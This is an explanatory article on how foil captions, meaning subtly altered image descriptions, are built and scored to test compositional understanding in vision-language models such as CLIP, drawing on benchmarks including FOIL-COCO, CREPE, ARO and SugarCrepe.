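# Foil Captions as Tests of Compositional Understanding in Vision-Language Models

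## What is a foil caption, and how is a model scored on it?

A foil caption is an image description that someone has altered slightly so that it no longer fits the image. Researchers use foils to test vision-language models, which are AI systems that process images and text together. They give a model an image, its true caption and a foil, and check which caption the model rates as the better match. Because the change is small, a model that relies only on most of the words fitting the image will often rate the foil higher. To be reliably right, it has to derive the sentence's meaning from its parts and how they combine, which researchers call compositional understanding.

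Suppose the true caption of a photograph is "a brown dog on a red sofa next to a white cat". Changing "sofa" to "bench" gives a replace foil, which is false because the photograph has no bench. Exchanging the colours of the two animals gives a swap foil, "a white dog on a red sofa next to a brown cat". The swap foil has exactly the same words as the true caption, so a model that only checks whether the named objects and colours appear in the picture will catch the replace foil and miss the swap foil.

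Other names for foils include hard negatives, decoys and distractors. *HNC* (Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues, 2023) defines a positive caption as one that correctly describes some part of the image, even if it doesn't cover the rest. A hard negative changes one piece of information in a positive caption, which makes it false. So "a white cat" is a positive caption for the photograph, even though it leaves out the sofa.

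### Atoms and the five types of foil

To make foils in bulk, researchers need a list of what is in each picture. They often use a scene graph, which records an image's objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For the photograph, it would hold three objects (dog, sofa, cat), three attributes (brown, red, white) and two relations (the dog is on the sofa, the cat is next to the dog). *CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark built from scene graphs, calls each of these eight items an atom. Atoms combine into compounds such as "brown dog" or "dog on sofa". Binding means attaching each attribute or role to the right object, and the swap foil above gets only the binding wrong.

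Most foils in the literature come from one of five edits:

| Type | The edit | Example for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | A new atom takes the place of an old one | a brown dog on a red bench next to a white cat |
| Swap | Two atoms of the same kind trade places | a white dog on a red sofa next to a brown cat |
| Add | The caption gains an atom that is not in the picture | a brown dog on a red sofa next to a white cat and a parrot |
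| Negate | The caption gains a "no" or "not" | there is no brown dog on a red sofa next to a white cat |
| Shuffle | The words change order | sofa next to a white cat a brown dog on a red |

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides these further by the kind of atom. Its foils replace objects, attributes or relations, but swap only objects or attributes, because swapping two relations mostly produces nonsense. Negation can apply to the whole caption, as in the table, or to a single atom ("a dog that is not brown").

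In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffle captions by moving only the nouns and adjectives, moving everything except those, reordering blocks of three words, or scrambling the words inside each block. The example in the table reorders blocks of three words, which produces nonsense that can hardly be called false of the photograph. Moving only the nouns and adjectives could give "a white sofa on a brown cat next to a red dog", which is grammatical and plainly false.

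Foils can also be sorted by the aspect of language they test. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) has separate sets for existence, singular and plural, counting, spatial relations, actions, and what a pronoun refers to. Many of these foils are replacements ("four zebras" becomes "six zebras"), and one set is made of swaps (a man shouting at a woman becomes a woman shouting at a man).

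### The score and the rule

The simplest models to test are contrastive ones, such as OpenAI's CLIP or Google's SigLIP. A contrastive model has an image encoder, which turns the image *I* into a vector (a long list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns the caption *c* into a vector of the same length without access to the image. The score *s(I, c)* is the similarity of the two vectors, usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Training raises the scores of matching image-caption pairs and lowers the scores of mismatched ones.

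Given such a score, the model passes an item when

*s(I, true caption) > s(I, foil)*

and its result on the test is the share of items that it passes. Parcalabescu and colleagues call this pairwise ranking accuracy. With one foil per item, guessing gives 50%. The size of the margin does not matter, and neither does the level of the scores. A model that rates both captions as excellent matches still passes if the true one comes out a hair ahead.

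Checking only whether a model scores the true caption above the foil is a lenient test. A stricter one presents a single caption at a time and asks whether it matches the image, so the model also needs a cut-off score. Parcalabescu and colleagues ran both tests on ViLBERT, a 2019 model, using a sample of items in which the foil replaced one noun. ViLBERT scored the true caption above the foil in 86.9% of pairs. When it judged captions singly, it was right only 55.9% of the time, because it accepted nearly every caption and rejected just 12.9% of the foils. Its scores contained information about the mismatch, but its verdicts used almost none of it.

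Generative vision-language models, which take images as input and answer in text, have no built-in similarity score. One substitute is the probability that the model assigns to the caption given the image. Hodosh and Hockenmaier (2016) tested this on a caption generator in *Focused Evaluation for Image Description with Binary Forced-Choice Tasks*. Each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so shorter captions tend to score higher. Given a full true sentence and a bare phrase from it naming the scene, the generator scored the full sentence higher in 7.4% of cases. When the short phrase was correct and the longer sentence was false, it scored the phrase higher in 94.2%. After a correction for length, these accuracies became 97.3% and 5.5%. The effect of length is small for most replace and swap foils, which are about as long as the true caption, but add foils are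 longer by design.

The other substitute is to ask the model yes/no questions. In *From Training-Free to Adaptive* (2024), the generative model LLaVA-1.5 gets two questions per item and passes only if it answers "yes" for the caption and "no" for the foil. A model that answers at random passes a quarter of the items on average, and a model that always answers "yes" passes none. A score of 40% would therefore be worse than guessing under the ranking rule but better than guessing under this one, so the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

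### Several foils at once

Some tests set several foils against one true caption. The usual measure is then Recall@1, the share of images for which the true caption scores higher than every foil. With *h* foils there are *h* + 1 captions, and a guessing model puts each of them on top equally often, so chance is 1/(*h* + 1). The benchmarks differ a good deal on this:

| Test | Foils per image | Chance |
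|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe | 1 | 50% |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, attribute and relation swaps | 1 | 50% |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, shuffles | 4 | 20% |
| CREPE, longer captions, one foil type at a time | 5 | 16.7% |
| CREPE, short captions, two foil types together | 10 | 9.1% |

A raw percentage is hard to interpret without the chance level in this column. In *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) reran CLIP on two of the tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. It scored 61.4% on attribute swaps and 47.7% on shuffled COCO captions. The second score is lower but more than twice the chance level for its test, while the first is only about eleven points above chance.

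Here is how the measures work on the photograph, with invented similarity scores and one foil of each type:

| Caption | Invented score | True caption scores higher? |
|---|---|---|
| True caption | 0.31 | |
| Replace foil | 0.25 | yes |
| Swap foil | 0.32 | no |
| Add foil | 0.30 | yes |
| Negate foil | 0.33 | no |
| Shuffle foil | 0.28 | yes |

If the five foils are scored as separate pairs, the model passes three, or 60%, against a chance level of 50%. If they are scored together as one item, the model fails because the negated caption scores highest, and the item adds a zero to a Recall@1 average for which chance is 16.7%. The model would have passed a test that used only replace foils and failed one that used only swap foils. All of these results come from the same six scores, so a foil result is hard to interpret without knowing the type and number of foils and the scoring rule.

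### Where the method came from

The first tests of this kind came from dissatisfaction with how researchers graded image captioning. By 2016 the best systems beat humans on some automatic measures, a result few people trusted. Hodosh and Hockenmaier responded with tasks in which a model chooses between two captions for a photograph from Flickr30K, a collection that centres on people and animals doing things. In the 296 pairs of their "switch people" task, the foil exchanges two people in the caption, so that a man holding a child becomes a child holding a man. A ranking model that averaged the words and ignored their order scored 50.0%, and ranking models that used word order scored 52.0%. The caption generator scored 69.3%, but a simple language model with no access to the image scored 69.8%. The generator had probably learned which sentences are plausible, as Hodosh and Hockenmaier themselves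 suggest.

A few months later, *Understanding Image and Text Simultaneously* (Ding, Goodman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a multiple-choice version with one true caption and four decoys. A program picked the decoys from real captions of other images for their similarity to the true one. At least two of three human raters chose the true caption on 82.8% of 1,000 items, and the models scored about 20 points lower. But such a decoy can be wrong in several ways at once (the animal, the number and the ground), so a correct answer does not show which difference the model detected.

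Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, removed that ambiguity by allowing a single wrong word. Their dataset, FOIL-COCO, starts from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with at least five human captions each and labels for the objects in them. They built the foils in four steps:

1. They paired nouns from the same broad category, such as bicycle with motorcycle or bird with dog, which gave 472 pairs.
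2. They put different pairs into the training and test sets, so that a model could not simply memorise which replacements occur.
3. They replaced a noun only if more than one caption of the image mentioned it, and only with an object that the COCO labels did not list for that image.
4. From all the foils for an image they kept the hardest, meaning the one that an existing captioning model found most probable.

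The result was 297,268 pairs of a true caption and a foil, on 97,847 images. Shekhar and colleagues set three tasks: say whether a caption is right or wrong, point to the wrong word, and supply the right one. The first task presents one caption at a time, with no pair to compare. They chose this deliberately, since they considered picking the better of several captions an easier problem. Their results on it were:

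| Accuracy, task 1 | Overall | On true captions | On foils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 55.6% | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| Simple image-plus-text model | 61.1% | 89.2% | 33.0% |
| Best question-answering model | 64.1% | 91.9% | 36.4% |
| Captioning model | 42.2% | 39.0% | 45.4% |
| Humans, majority of three | 92.9% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

The best model scored 14 points above chance, and nearly all of its success came from calling captions correct. It accepted almost two thirds of the foils as correct. On the second task, with the choice narrowed to the nouns, it identified the incorrect word 38.8% of the time, compared with 23.3% for chance and 97.0% for people. On the third, the two question-answering models named the right replacement in under 5% of cases. The captioning model did much better, at 22.2%, perhaps because predicting a missing word is close to what it was built for.

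Performance also depended heavily on which nouns were swapped. One of the question-answering models detected every foil that replaced "racket" with "glove", but only 0.4% of those that replaced "zebra" with "giraffe". Even people made mistakes when the replacement was close enough to the original. All the annotators accepted a caption that described a cat next to an "opened keyboard" when the cat was lying next to an open laptop.

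Parcalabescu and colleagues found that GPT-2, a language model with no access to the images, picked the true caption in 80.7% of pairs from a sample of the dataset. A score that far above 50% without the picture means the text itself contains clues, although some of the increase over the text-only model's 55.6% may come from the more lenient pairwise rule. Shekhar and colleagues had interpreted the 55.6% as a sign that the wording contained few clues.

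On the same sample, CLIP reached 88.8%. FOIL-COCO has since also been used to check caption metrics, the programs that grade machine-written captions. The current practice, described in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), is to count how often a metric gives the original caption a higher score than the foil. The best metrics compared in *DISCODE* (2025) score the original higher about 98% of the time. *Rigel* (2026), a metric for image and video captions, was still tested on FOIL-COCO, while *BEiTScore* (2026) was tested on a successor, nocaps-FOIL, which makes the same one-noun replacement in captions of photographs showing objects outside COCO's categories.

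## Why does a swapped caption test composition when ordinary retrieval does not?

A model cannot reject a swap foil just by recognising individual words. In ordinary retrieval, where a model searches a large collection for the caption that belongs to an image, recognising individual words is often enough because captions of other images mostly use different words.

### What a bag-of-words model can pass

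Suppose that a model scores every word of a caption against the image separately and adds up the results:

*s(I, c) = g(I, w₁) + g(I, w₂) + … + g(I, wₙ)*

Here *w₁* to *wₙ* are the words of the caption *c*, and *g(I, w)* measures how well the word *w* fits the image *I*. This is the simplest bag-of-words model. For the swap foil of the dog photograph, which trades the animals' colours, the model adds the same twelve numbers as for the true caption, in a different order:

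*s(I, true caption) − s(I, swap foil) = 0*

The two captions get the same score no matter how good *g* is. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, the model scores 50% on average. Shuffle foils tie with the original caption for the same reason.

A replace foil that changes "sofa" to "bench" gives a different result:

*s(I, true caption) − s(I, replace foil) = g(I, sofa) − g(I, bench)*

The model passes whenever it detects a sofa and no bench in the picture. With a good enough *g*, it would pass every foil of this kind without representing which animal is brown. This is why swap foils test binding, while replace foils mostly test recognition. Foils that replace certain relations are an exception. A photograph of a dog on a sofa also shows a sofa under a dog, so "on" and "under" both fit it, and a model must represent which object is where to reject "a dog under a sofa".

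Lo (2026) proves in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* that the tie affects any contrastive model whose text encoder responds only to which words occur, whether or not it uses addition. Such an encoder gives both captions the same vector, so no image encoder can separate them.

Real text encoders do take some account of word order, so in practice the two vectors differ a little. Lo shows that the score margin between two captions can never exceed the distance between their vectors. He measured that distance for 14 contrastive models on 4,757 SugarCrepe items, and compared it with how often the models chose the true caption:

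| SugarCrepe foils | Average distance between the two captions' vectors | Accuracy (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap objects | 0.266 | 64.9% |
| Swap attributes | 0.305 | 68.4% |
| Replace a relation | 0.339 | 70.1% |
| Replace an attribute | 0.410 | 82.8% |
| Replace an object | 0.490 | 92.9% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, although it rests on only five points. Individual items show a similar pattern. The models were right 58% of the time on the tenth of items with the closest caption vectors and 93% of the time on the tenth with the most distant. A small distance limits the margin between the two captions' scores but doesn't determine which caption scores higher, so it explains why swaps are hard better than it predicts any particular answer. Replaced relations are nearly as hard as swaps, as the "on" and "under" example would suggest.

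### Retrieval with scrambled captions

In retrieval, a model must pick the caption of the dog photograph from thousands of captions of other images. Few of them mention a dog, a sofa and a cat, so adding up word scores would often be enough to find the right one. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much real models need word order for this task. They scrambled the words of every caption in the standard test sets of COCO (5,000 images) and Flickr30k (1,000 images), then had models match the images with the scrambled captions. Unlike in a shuffle foil test, the original sentence was not among the candidates, so a model did not have to tell correct word order from scrambled word order.

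The experiment used four partial shuffles of the captions and a fifth that reorders all the words. A second version left the captions alone, cut each image into four rows, four columns or nine patches, and rearranged the pieces.

The table gives Recall@1 and then Recall@5, the percentage of images with a correct caption in the first five results. BLIP, X-VLM and Flava are vision-language models from the same period as the experiment. The versions of BLIP and X-VLM had extra training on the dataset in question.

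| Model and test set | Nothing shuffled | Nouns and adjectives shuffled | All words shuffled | Nine image patches shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | 50.3 / 74.8 | 42.0 / 68.4 | 34.1 / 60.8 | 28.4 / 53.1 |
| BLIP, COCO | 81.4 / 95.3 | 71.0 / 90.7 | 69.0 / 89.9 | 59.4 / 81.7 |
| X-VLM, COCO | 79.1 / 94.7 | 65.5 / 88.4 | 63.3 / 87.9 | 46.3 / 76.0 |
| Flava, COCO | 45.4 / 78.8 | 33.5 / 64.5 | 33.8 / 63.1 | 18.2 / 44.9 |
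| CLIP, Flickr30k | 78.4 / 95.0 | 69.0 / 90.9 | 58.7 / 85.4 | 55.9 / 81.4 |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 97.2 / 99.9 | 91.9 / 99.3 | 90.2 / 98.8 | 87.5 / 97.3 |
| X-VLM, Flickr30k | 96.7 / 100 | 88.1 / 98.7 | 86.9 / 98.2 | 85.5 / 97.1 |
| Flava, Flickr30k | 70.7 / 94.1 | 57.3 / 86.9 | 50.4 / 81.7 | 40.4 / 72.5 |

Rows and columns did less damage than patches. CLIP's Recall@1 on COCO was 40.2% with shuffled rows and 41.0% with shuffled columns.

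Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the retrieval losses from shuffling caption words marginal for most models. That is fair for BLIP, whose Recall@5 on Flickr30k fell by about one point when they shuffled all the words, but it understates the loss for CLIP, whose Recall@1 on COCO fell by a third. Even so, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for one in three COCO images without usable word order, while random guessing would do so for roughly one in 5,000. A model can therefore get most of its retrieval performance from the words alone.

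The losses are also an imperfect measure of what word order contributes. A scrambled sentence is unlike the training data, so the text encoder may recognise individual words less well. A fairer comparison is between shuffling only the nouns and adjectives, which breaks the bindings, and shuffling everything else, which leaves the nouns and adjectives in place. CLIP's Recall@1 on COCO was almost the same for both, at 42.0% and 41.5%. BLIP did worse when the bindings were broken (71.0% against 76.7%), so it seems to have used them somewhat.

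A model can score high on retrieval and very poorly on foils. BLIP ranked a correct caption first for 81.4% of COCO images, but when the options were the original caption and four shuffled versions of it, BLIP ranked the original first only 32.1% of the time, against a chance level of 20%.

### Why training gives little reason to learn word order

Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in contrastive training, which is itself a form of retrieval. Each training step takes a batch of *N* images with their *N* captions and computes the similarity *sᵢⱼ* between every image *i* and every caption *j*. For each image the training procedure tries to reduce the loss

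*Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]*

where *τ* is a number that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images. The loss falls when an image's own caption scores higher than the others in the batch. OpenAI trained CLIP with batches of about 32,000 pairs, so each image had a great many wrong captions to compete with. But these captions described other images, and it would be rare for one of them to contain the same words in another arrangement. A model that learns to tell a brown dog beside a white cat from a white dog beside a brown cat gains almost nothing from it.

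The experiment showed that four trained models can do well at retrieval on two test sets when word order is gone. The rest is an inference, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues present as a hypothesis. They did not count how often rearranged captions occur in web-scale training data or train models from scratch on differently composed batches. They did fine-tune CLIP with swapped captions added to each batch, and the resulting model, NegCLIP, did better on their foils.

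*A Fistful of Words* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) provides some direct evidence from training. The researchers trained contrastive models on about 2.9 million image-caption pairs from the web, after turning 90% of the captions into short word lists. They shuffled the words, removed function words and very common words, and kept at most four, which cut the average caption from 10.3 words to 3.2. Without further training, the model scored 30.1% at sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, compared with 29.5% for a model trained on intact captions, so sentence structure did not help on this task. However, naming the main object in a photograph does not require binding, and both encoders had already learned from images or text alone before the contrastive training.

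Lo turns the batch explanation into a bound, using a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image, *log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)*, where *m* is the margin by which the true caption wins. When the wrong caption is a swap, a bag-of-words model has a margin of zero, so its loss is *log 2*, or about 0.69. On other wrong captions it does nearly as well as a model that binds, as long as captions with different words are easy to tell apart. So if a fraction *π* of the wrong captions are rearrangements of the true one, learning to bind lowers the average loss by at most about 0.69*π*. If one wrong caption in 10,000 is a rearrangement, that is about 0.00007. Even for a model that consistently prefers the wrong arrangement, the penalty is only *π* times the average margin.

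This does not prove that training must produce a bag-of-words model. The model with the lowest possible loss still binds, and Lo leaves open both which of the solutions with nearly equal loss training will find and what happens with many wrong captions at once. A batch of 32,000 gives a rearrangement many more chances to appear than a single comparison does.

If the hypothesis is right, adding swaps to training should improve binding, and an experiment on COCO that Lo reports partly supports this. As the rate of swapped captions went from zero to one, accuracy on swaps rose from 62% to 70% while retrieval scores stayed flat, so a researcher who looked only at retrieval would have missed the improvement. The gain is modest, which suggests that a shortage of rearranged captions is only part of the problem. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding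 in CLIP*, point out that earlier attempts to add hard negatives in training had not fully solved the binding problem, and look for the cause in other properties of the data.

The architecture may also contribute to the problem, because it represents each image and each caption with a single vector. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues formally that two scenes with swapped attributes end up with identical vectors. Its derivation assumes, among other things, that each attribute is equally similar to both objects. Lo shows that any result of this kind needs an extra assumption like that one. Vectors of CLIP's size, with 512 numbers, can in principle satisfy every ranking and swap condition for scenes of up to 256 objects. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) trained small contrastive-style models from scratch on synthetic scenes. When the training data covered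 enough of the possible combinations, the models matched attributes to objects correctly even in combinations they had never seen.

### What a swap result can and cannot tell

A model can fail a swap item for reasons other than binding. If it cannot tell brown from white, or does not detect the cat, its choice between the two captions is close to random. *Auto-Comp* (2026), a pipeline that builds such tests automatically, tests recognition separately with single-object scenes, for which the wrong captions change only the object or its colour. The models' accuracy dropped sharply when scenes held more than one object, which suggests that binding was the cause. A swap foil is also a bad test if it happens to be true of the image, as when both animals are brown and white.

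Even when a model recognises objects well, choosing the swapped caption does not show that it has lost the information about which attribute belongs to which object. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. CLIP chose between the true and the swapped caption barely better than chance. They then trained linear classifiers on CLIP's vectors to report the colour of a given object. For object-colour pairs absent from the training data, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image vector and 100% from the text vector, compared with about 12% for guessing.

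As a baseline for those figures, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects. Classifiers on these bag-of-words encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text, which leaves a wide gap for images and a narrower one for text. The researchers found stronger evidence by leaving both encoders unchanged and training a single linear transformation of the text vectors, with swapped captions as wrong answers. This raised accuracy on swaps from 58% to 95%. Much of the binding information was therefore already in the vectors, but the similarity score did not use it.

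Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of the vectors for its objects, which is why a classifier can recover the objects. But CLIP has no simple rule for building the vector of a brown dog from "brown" and "dog", so the image and text encoders can build it differently. If a model fails on a swap foil, that is evidence that its score ignores binding, but not that its image encoder cannot tell the two scenes apart.

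A bag-of-words model gives both captions in a swap the same score, so its accuracy over a large test cannot fall far below 50%. Flava chose the true caption in only about a quarter of relation swaps in the tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, so it must have been responding to word order in some way that favoured the wrong caption.

Passing is just as easy to misread. One correct answer means little when guessing succeeds half the time, and even on 100 items a guesser will score 60 or more about 3% of the time. A larger risk is that one caption is more plausible than the other. A model can choose "the horse is eating the grass" over "the grass is eating the horse" without using the picture.

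A second image that matches the swapped caption would expose this. Suppose the image encoder gives the same vector to a brown dog with a white cat and to a white dog with a brown cat. The model must then prefer the same caption for both photographs, so, barring a tie, it gets exactly one right. Lo proves this for contrastive models. Most foil tests include only the existing photograph, which tends to show the more plausible arrangement, so a model that can't bind attributes to objects in images can still score well above chance.

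## How are foils built from a scene graph?

A swap foil tests binding only if it is false of the image, so a program that writes foils in bulk needs a record of what each image shows. Much of that record comes from Visual Genome, a set of more than 100,000 photographs. Annotators labelled the objects, attributes and relations in each photograph and drew a bounding box around each object. Four collections of foils use these labels, some through GQA, a later refinement of Visual Genome's scene graphs. Of the four, CREPE has the most detailed rules for building foils.

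### From graph to caption

Suppose that the dog photograph measures 800 by 600 pixels and that its annotators left this record (the pixel positions are invented):

| Object | Attribute | Relation | Box, left to right | Box, top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | red | | 100–700 | 250–550 |
| dog | brown | on the sofa | 200–420 | 200–420 |
| cat | white | next to the dog | 430–560 | 270–410 |

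The graph's eight atoms form five compounds: red sofa, brown dog, white cat, dog on sofa, and cat next to dog.

To test longer captions, CREPE first chooses a length *n* between 4 and 12 atoms. A program then takes a random walk through the graph, starting at a random object. At each step, it adds a compound attached to the current object that contributes at least one new atom. After adding an attribute, it stays at the same object, and after adding a relation, it moves to the object at the other end. If it runs out of connected objects, it picks another at random from elsewhere in the graph. The walk stops at *n* atoms, and CREPE discards walks that fall short.

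One possible walk through the dog photograph goes like this:

| Move | New atoms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the sofa | sofa | 1 |
| Add an attribute | red | 2 |
| Add a relation and move to the dog | on, dog | 4 |
| Add an attribute | brown | 5 |
| Add a relation and move to the cat | next to, cat | 7 |
| Add an attribute | white | 8 |

For *n* = 4 the walk would end in the third row, and for *n* = 8 it covers the whole graph.

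Next, the program crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the boxes of all the objects it has collected. Here the crop runs from 100 to 700 across and from 200 to 550 down, which is 600 by 350 pixels. It has to pass three size filters:

- It must contain at least 40,000 pixels (this one has 210,000).
- It must fill at least 10% of the photograph (this one fills 44%).
- Its width divided by its height must lie between 0.5 and 2 (here the ratio is 1.7).

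Ma and colleagues also remove near-duplicate crops, which they define as crops that overlap by more than 75%.

The last step turns the atoms into a sentence. For *n* = 4 a template puts each attribute in front of its object and strings the objects together with their relations, which gives "dog on red sofa". For longer captions the program uses GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. The prompt has one line for the objects with their attributes and one for the relations:

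- OBJECTS: red sofa; brown dog; white cat
- RELATIONS: dog on sofa; cat next to dog

Ma and colleagues prompt GPT-3 with five hand-written examples of the same length, followed by the atoms the caption should include. GPT-3 might return "a brown dog on a red sofa next to a white cat". They discard any caption that leaves out an atom. They also avoid captions that repeat an object ("a lamb and a lamb") or use vague modifiers ("many lampposts"), so that the number of atoms fairly measures how much information a caption contains.

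### The rules for CREPE's foils

Each true caption gets five foils of a type. A model usually faces one type at a time, although Ma and colleagues also ran a version with all fifteen foils at once. For the eight-atom caption, the rules allow the following set:

| Type | What changes | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | sofa becomes bench | a brown dog on a red bench next to a white cat |
| Replace | brown becomes yellow | a yellow dog on a red sofa next to a white cat |
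| Replace | white becomes black | a brown dog on a red sofa next to a black cat |
| Replace | cat becomes fox | a brown dog on a red sofa next to a white fox |
| Replace | on becomes off | a brown dog off a red sofa next to a white cat |
| Swap | brown and white | a white dog on a red sofa next to a brown cat |
| Swap | brown and red | a red dog on a brown sofa next to a white cat |
| Swap | red and white | a brown dog on a white sofa next to a red cat |
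| Swap | dog and sofa | a brown sofa on a red dog next to a white cat |
| Swap | sofa and cat | a brown dog on a red cat next to a white sofa |
| Negate | the whole caption | there is no brown dog on a red sofa next to a white cat |
| Negate | brown | a dog that is not brown on a red sofa next to a white cat |
| Negate | white | a brown dog on a red sofa next to a cat that is not white |
| Negate | on | a brown dog not on a red sofa next to a white cat |
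| Negate | sofa | a brown dog on a red object that is not a sofa, next to a white cat |

To make a "replace" foil, Ma and colleagues substitute a word from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The new word must be an antonym of the original or share its "grand-hypernym", the category two levels up. For example, "bench" can replace "sofa" because both are kinds of seat, and a seat is a kind of furniture. They restrict replacements this way because annotators never record everything, so a word missing from the graph may still describe the object. If a dog is white and furry but the graph has only "white", changing "white" to "furry" produces a true caption. The rule excludes this change because "furry" is not an antonym of "white" and doesn't share its grand-hypernym.

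This makes it less likely that a foil is true of the image, but the new word can still be strange. Ma and colleagues use BERT, a language model, to choose the most sensible candidates, but their published examples include "a laptop and paper on a matrix" and "boat on the soda". Later researchers therefore turned to stronger language models. Hsieh and colleagues, for example, had ChatGPT write foils.

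**Swap.** Write *G* for the graph, and suppose that attribute *a* belongs to object *o* and attribute *a′* to object *o′*. The program may exchange the attributes only if

*(a, o′) ∉ G* and *(a′, o) ∉ G*

A swap is allowed only if neither new pairing is already in the graph. If the graph has a brown dog and a white cat, exchanging the colors would pair "brown" with the cat and "white" with the dog. Neither pairing is in the graph, so the program allows the swap. If the cat were both brown and white, the program would reject it. This rule is stricter than necessary, because one false pairing, such as "a white dog", is enough to make the caption false.

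The program can swap two objects if they are the two ends of one relation, as with the dog and the sofa, or if they have no relation to each other, as with the sofa and the cat, as long as the swap doesn't reproduce the same graph. It may also move a single attribute to another object that lacks it. In four-atom captions, it may rearrange atoms of one kind in any way.

The first of these situations has a gap because "next to" works in both directions. Exchanging the ends of "a brown dog next to a white cat" can give "a white cat next to a brown dog", which is also true. Ma and colleagues add a second filter for swaps that should catch this case. It uses RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A harder case arises if the cat is also sitting on the sofa, as its box suggests, but the annotators did not record it. Then "a white cat on a red sofa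 next to a brown dog" is true. Human raters judged only about 70% of the swap foils to be actually false.

**Negate.** Negating a whole true caption always makes it false, but negating a single atom may produce a caption that fits something else in the picture. "A dog that is not brown on a red sofa" would be true if a second, black dog lay on the sofa. So before negating an attribute, the program checks that no other object lacks it but otherwise matches the original. For a relation, it checks that no identical pair of objects has a different relation. For an object, it checks that nothing else has the same attributes and relations. For example, if the graph recorded that the dog was lying on a red blanket spread over the sofa, the program could not use the last foil in the table.

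### Why short captions rarely get swap foils

Five different swaps are a lot to ask of a short caption. "Dog on red sofa" has only three: "red dog on sofa", "red sofa on dog" and "sofa on red dog". The photograph would therefore not enter the swap test at *n* = 4, and few others do. Dividing the published foil counts by five shows how many captions have a full set:

| Atoms | True captions | With replace foils | With swap foils | With negate foils |
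|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,508 | 1,258 | 27 | 502 |
| 8 | 2,247 | 2,241 | 991 | 2,042 |
| 12 | 1,878 | 2,001 | 1,578 | 1,942 |

In the last row, two of these figures exceed the number of true captions, so the published counts aren't fully consistent. The swap column still shows that the swap test has only 27 captions at four atoms, so each answer changes a model's score by almost four points.

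Ma and colleagues gave a total of 278,000 foils in their conference abstract, but the total in the later revision is 183,855. Most of the difference comes from swap foils, which fell from 81,680 to 33,260 overall and from 6,310 to 135 for four-atom captions. The 278,000 figure fits the conference tables only if it includes a true caption for every five foils. Without those captions, the tables add up to 232,275.

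### CREPE's short captions

A second part of CREPE tests whether models cope with combinations missing from their training data. For the test captions, Ma and colleagues use the short descriptions of image regions that Visual Genome's annotators wrote, so they need no random walk. They use a parser to turn the captions of three public training sets (CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M) into scene graphs and list the atoms and compounds in each set. They then sort the test captions into those whose compounds all occur in the training set, those with a new compound made of familiar atoms, and those with a new atom.

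In a hand check of 20 captions from LAION-400M, the parser found only 36% of the attributes, so some compounds that count as new must have occurred in training.

Captions in the first two groups get four replace foils and six compound foils. A compound foil splits the atoms of one compound between two compounds and fills the gaps with wrong atoms, so "a brown dog" might become "a black dog and a brown fox". The foil keeps every original word but is always longer than the true caption. Captions with a new atom get no foils, because the rules produced valid foils for very few of them.

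### ARO: swaps between large objects

Yuksekgonul and colleagues named their benchmark ARO, for attribution, relation and order. The first two parts come from GQA's scene graphs and contain only swaps. The procedure is simpler than CREPE's:

1. Drop every object narrower than a quarter of the image's width or shorter than a quarter of its height.
2. Pair up the remaining objects. For the relation test, they must belong to different categories. For the attribution test, they must be different objects with different attributes.
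3. Crop the image to the smallest box that contains both.
4. Fill in a template. Relations use "the [object 1] is [relation] [object 2]", and attributes use "the [attribute 1] [object 1] and the [attribute 2] [object 2]".
5. Exchange the objects or the attributes to get the foil.
6. Remove symmetric relations such as "near" and "next to".

In the dog photograph, an object must be at least 200 pixels wide and 150 high to be used. The cat measures 130 by 140, so it is excluded, which also rules out the swap between a brown dog and a white cat. The dog and the sofa remain and give one item for each test. The relation item pairs "the dog is on the sofa" with "the sofa is on the dog", and the attribution item pairs "the brown dog and the red sofa" with "the red dog and the brown sofa".

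Step 6 lets ARO avoid the problem with "next to", but ARO's steps don't include a check like CREPE's that the new pairings are missing from the graph. "Small" and "brown" are one of ARO's attribute pairs. Suppose a dog and the table beside it are both small and brown, but an annotator records only "small" for the dog and "brown" for the table. Swapping the adjectives would produce a true caption. CREPE's check would miss this too, but it would reject the swapped caption if the graph listed both attributes for both objects.

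The relation test has 23,937 items covering 48 relations, and the attribution test has 28,748 items covering 117 pairs of attributes. The items are spread very unevenly across relations. "To the left of" and "to the right of" have 7,741 items each, together 65% of the total, and the equal counts suggest that the graphs record each such pair in both directions. "On" has 1,684 items and "wearing" has 949, while "beneath" and "grazing on" have ten each. Yuksekgonul and colleagues average over relations, so the ten "beneath" items count as much toward the headline score as the 7,741 "to the left of" items. An average over items would mostly reflect how well a model tells left from right.

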